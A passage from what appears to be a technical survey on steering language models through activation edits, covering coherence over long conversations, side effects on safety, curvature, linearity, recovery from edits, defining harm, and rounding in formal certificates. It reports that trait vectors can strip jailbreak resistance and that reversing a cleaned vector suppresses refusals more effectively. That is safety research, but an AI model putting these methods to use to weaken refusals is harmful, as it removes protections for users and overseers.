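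| Method | First reply | Last reply |
|---|---|---|
| Usual difference of averages | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT, which edits several layers | 52% | 37% |
| Xenos and colleagues' vector | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt, no edit | 91% | 71% |

The usual vector drove the model into repetition loops. Xenos and colleagues' vector leaves out directions along which unrelated concepts also vary. Its losses came from reduced fluency, since the share of on-concept replies rose from 95% to 98%. The system prompt's results also declined, which means that long conversations reduce performance even without an edit. The figures also don't separate the effect of the altered cache from that of the repetitive text the model rereads.

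Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B (*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, 2026). They gave the model a malicious system prompt and used steering to restore honesty or compassion. Adding a fixed vector to every token produced the most repetition in both tests. With this method, coherence also declined over ten turns of emotional support, but not over five turns of questions about a concealed failure. Two selective methods, which edit only tokens whose component along the steering direction is below a threshold, kept coherence steady in both tests. Steering throughout a conversation therefore doesn't have to make it incoherent. A badly placed threshold can still degrade the model, though. On Llama, ordinary text often fell near or below the honesty threshold, and one of the selective methods lowered scores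 on general benchmarks.

One position can also carry a lot of information forward. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single input vector to make a frozen model reproduce a chosen text. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced texts of up to 1,568 tokens, or 792 tokens of random words, with over 99% of tokens correct. On passages from books, the vector added about 1,094 correct tokens to those the model could predict without it. The ceiling is about 3,860 tokens from Llama's vocabulary, because the vector's 4,096 numbers of 16 bits hold 65,536 bits.

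The model was given the correct preceding tokens at every step of this test. A full-length text could contain up to 15 errors, and in free generation the first one might make the rest diverge. Even so, the trained vector could affect later positions only through attention, and attention's averaging didn't stop it from determining hundreds of tokens.

### Side effects at ordinary strengths

An edit meant for one purpose can change something else. This risk is more common than that of a vector trained to dictate a text, since few operators train one. Li and colleagues measured this side effect in their audit of steering vectors. They tested six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families. They built vectors for traits that don't explicitly concern refusal, such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, and applied them at strengths from $-1.5$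 to $1.5$ while the models responded to harmful requests.

On plain requests, steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. On requests that also contained a simple jailbreak, the share rose by up to 57 points for some traits and fell by up to 50 for others. Steering can therefore look fairly safe when tested only on plain requests and still remove much of the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

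Li and colleagues attribute these shifts to overlap with the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Under one kind of attack, a vector's cosine with this direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in its effect in the five larger models, but only 2% in the smallest. Removing the overlap from the vectors reduced the average shift in the larger models by only about 15% to 25%, so the overlap predicts the shifts in these models much better than it accounts for them. Li and colleagues suggest that most of the shift remains because refusal occupies several directions, or because later layers rebuild the component they removed.

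The curvature of the model's response offers a different explanation. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, define a loss for the steering vector $v$,

$$L(v)=\operatorname{average}_x\big[-\log p(y\mid x,v)\big],\qquad H=\nabla_v^2L,$$

where $y$ is a token that opens the desired response, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that". If $H$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$ in some direction, moving $v$ by $s$ in that direction changes the loss by $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$ in addition to the linear change. For $s=0.1$, this is 0.5 when $\lambda=100$ and 0.0005 when $\lambda=0.1$. Azizi and colleagues call the directions with the largest eigenvalues sharp.

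In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the 15 sharpest directions made up 1% to 5% of the usual steering vectors' squared length, so this sharp part was 10% to 22% as long as the whole vector. With Llama-3.1-8B, the steered next-token distribution had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 19 from the unsteered one, and removing the sharp part made the divergence three to four times smaller. The divergence is an average log-ratio of probabilities, and no log-ratio can exceed $2D$, so $D$ was at least about 9.5 before the removal, far outside the range where the bounds on text are useful. The divergence also grew along the text, roughly doubling with Qwen2.5-7B and rising 3.8-fold over 100 tokens with Mistral-7B.

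More worryingly, a vector built to strengthen refusal lowered Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to as little as 36%. Without its sharp part, the vector raised the rate to between 88% and 98%. Reversing the cleaned vector also suppresses refusals more effectively.

### Where linear predictions fail

Operators often reason that twice the strength gives twice the effect. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this by expanding the change in the model's loss in powers of the strength:

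$$\Delta L\approx g_1\alpha+\tfrac12g_2\alpha^2+\tfrac16g_3\alpha^3.$$

The post treats an edit as linear as long as the last two terms together are less than half the first term. With $g_1=1$, $g_2=4$ and $g_3=6$, this holds up to $\alpha=0.22$. At $\alpha=1$, their sum is three times the first term.

The author compared this prediction with measurements on six transformers and two models of another architecture. At a strength of 1, linearity failed on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method. Attribution patching, a popular shortcut that estimates an edit's effect from the gradient alone, captured 23% to 47% of the measured effect.

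An edit can stay within the linear range and still be unsafe. When the author limited an unlearning edit to that range, it removed less of the dangerous knowledge than the standard edit did and damaged general capabilities more. Linearity makes the effect of a small change in strength easier to predict, but the predicted effect can still be unwanted.

### Edits that do little, and models that recover

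Many edits have less effect than intended. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B had no effect, even though a small neural network could decode factual concepts from the activations there. The information did not lie along directions that the output layer turns into the relevant words.

Features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable directions, also vary widely in the strength they need. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest strength at which amplifying a feature raised refusals by ten percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 73 of 75 features did so within the tested range of up to 20. At layer 36, 46 of 100 never did. Steering those features in the opposite direction at a strength of 20 still reduced refusals substantially,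 so they weren't inert.

Models sometimes recover while the edit is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), the edits pushed models off the topic of a task. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted its own answer with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic. Smaller models did this less often, and suitable prompts or fine-tuning made it more common. Such recovery could protect a model against a hostile edit, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that it could also interfere with a beneficial one.

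An operator can't rely on a 3.8% recovery rate to stop a harmful edit. A corrective edit also gives no protection if it has no effect on the model's output or if the model undoes it, even when the edit satisfies its formula exactly.

### Defining the behaviour

An unusual advantage of the bounds on text is that they hold for every set of texts. If $D=0.01$ over 500 tokens, the edit can raise the probability of a harmful response by at most 11 percentage points, however harm is defined, so the bound can be used without specifying a definition.

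But this only compares the edited model with the unedited one. To claim that fewer than one response in a million is harmful, an operator needs to know how often the unedited model gives harmful responses, and measuring that requires a rule for sorting responses into harmful and harmless. A certificate of removal also needs such a rule, and Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be one for real harms.

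A rule can be computable and still be wrong. Khan and colleagues' keyword classifier recognized only 57.5% of refusals, so a measured rate of 23% could mean a true rate of 40%. For unsteered Mistral-7B, Azizi and colleagues' keyword-based classifier counted refusals in 12% of responses, while a judge model counted 52%. In the LessWrong post's comparison of two ways to steer a model's personality, the author's method won 37, 29 or 21 of 45 cases, depending on which model judged. A certificate that uses one of these rules proves a claim about the rule's output, which may differ from the behavior the rule is meant to detect. Good average accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because the proof also covers the texts the rule gets wrong, and an attacker will look for those texts.

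For many kinds of harm, the text doesn't contain enough information to decide whether it is harmful. The same paragraph about lethal doses can help a nurse prevent an accident or help someone cause a death. A person can also collect several harmless answers in separate conversations that add up to a dangerous one. If the response is a computer program, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it will ever produce a given result.

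Some narrower behaviours have exact definitions. For example, a program can check whether a model called the payment tool or printed a stored password. Certificates for such rules are conceivable and would cover a small but useful part of what people mean by safety.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most proofs about networks assume exact real numbers, but the deployed program rounds after almost every operation, so a certificate proved without a margin for error may hold for the ideal network but not for the program. Uddin and colleagues use 64-bit numbers, which cause errors of about $10^{-13}$ in their small models. They proved the toy network's certificates again with a margin of $10^{-9}$ and gave those for the threshold-gate transformer a margin of $10^{-6}$, so rounding can't invalidate them.

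Large language models usually run in much coarser arithmetic. Xenos and colleagues, for example, ran theirs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Storing logits of this size in bfloat16 can therefore shift each one by up to 0.06, six times the $D=0.01$ of the earlier example. The logits 20.01 and 20.06 both become 20, and an arbitrary rule then breaks the tie. Computing the logits in 32 bits avoids this last rounding, but many earlier roundings have already affected the final state.

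Rounding also changes the edit. Near 100, bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so adding 0.2 to a coordinate of 100 does nothing, and adding 0.3 increases it by 0.5. The vector that the program adds can therefore differ slightly from the intended vector that a proof describes.

The order of additions also affects the result. In bfloat16, $(256+1)+1$ gives 256, because 257 rounds down to 256, while $256+(1+1)$ gives 258. Hardware usually adds up long sums in 32 bits, which makes these discrepancies much smaller but doesn't eliminate them. Serving software may add in a different order when the batch size changes. The resulting difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs, which helps explain why generated text varies with batch size.

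A strict proof could treat each rounding, in every layer, as a small additional edit of up to 0.4% of the number's size. The sensitivity bounds then multiply these edits through each later layer. With the constant of 21 per layer from the earlier attention example, an error of 0.01 could grow to nearly 2,000 within four layers. Allowing for errors that large would make almost any sensitivity-based certificate for a deep model useless. Rounding affects range limits much less. Rounded attention weights still sum to very nearly one and a normalized vector still has very nearly its intended length, so a slightly larger bound covers the error.
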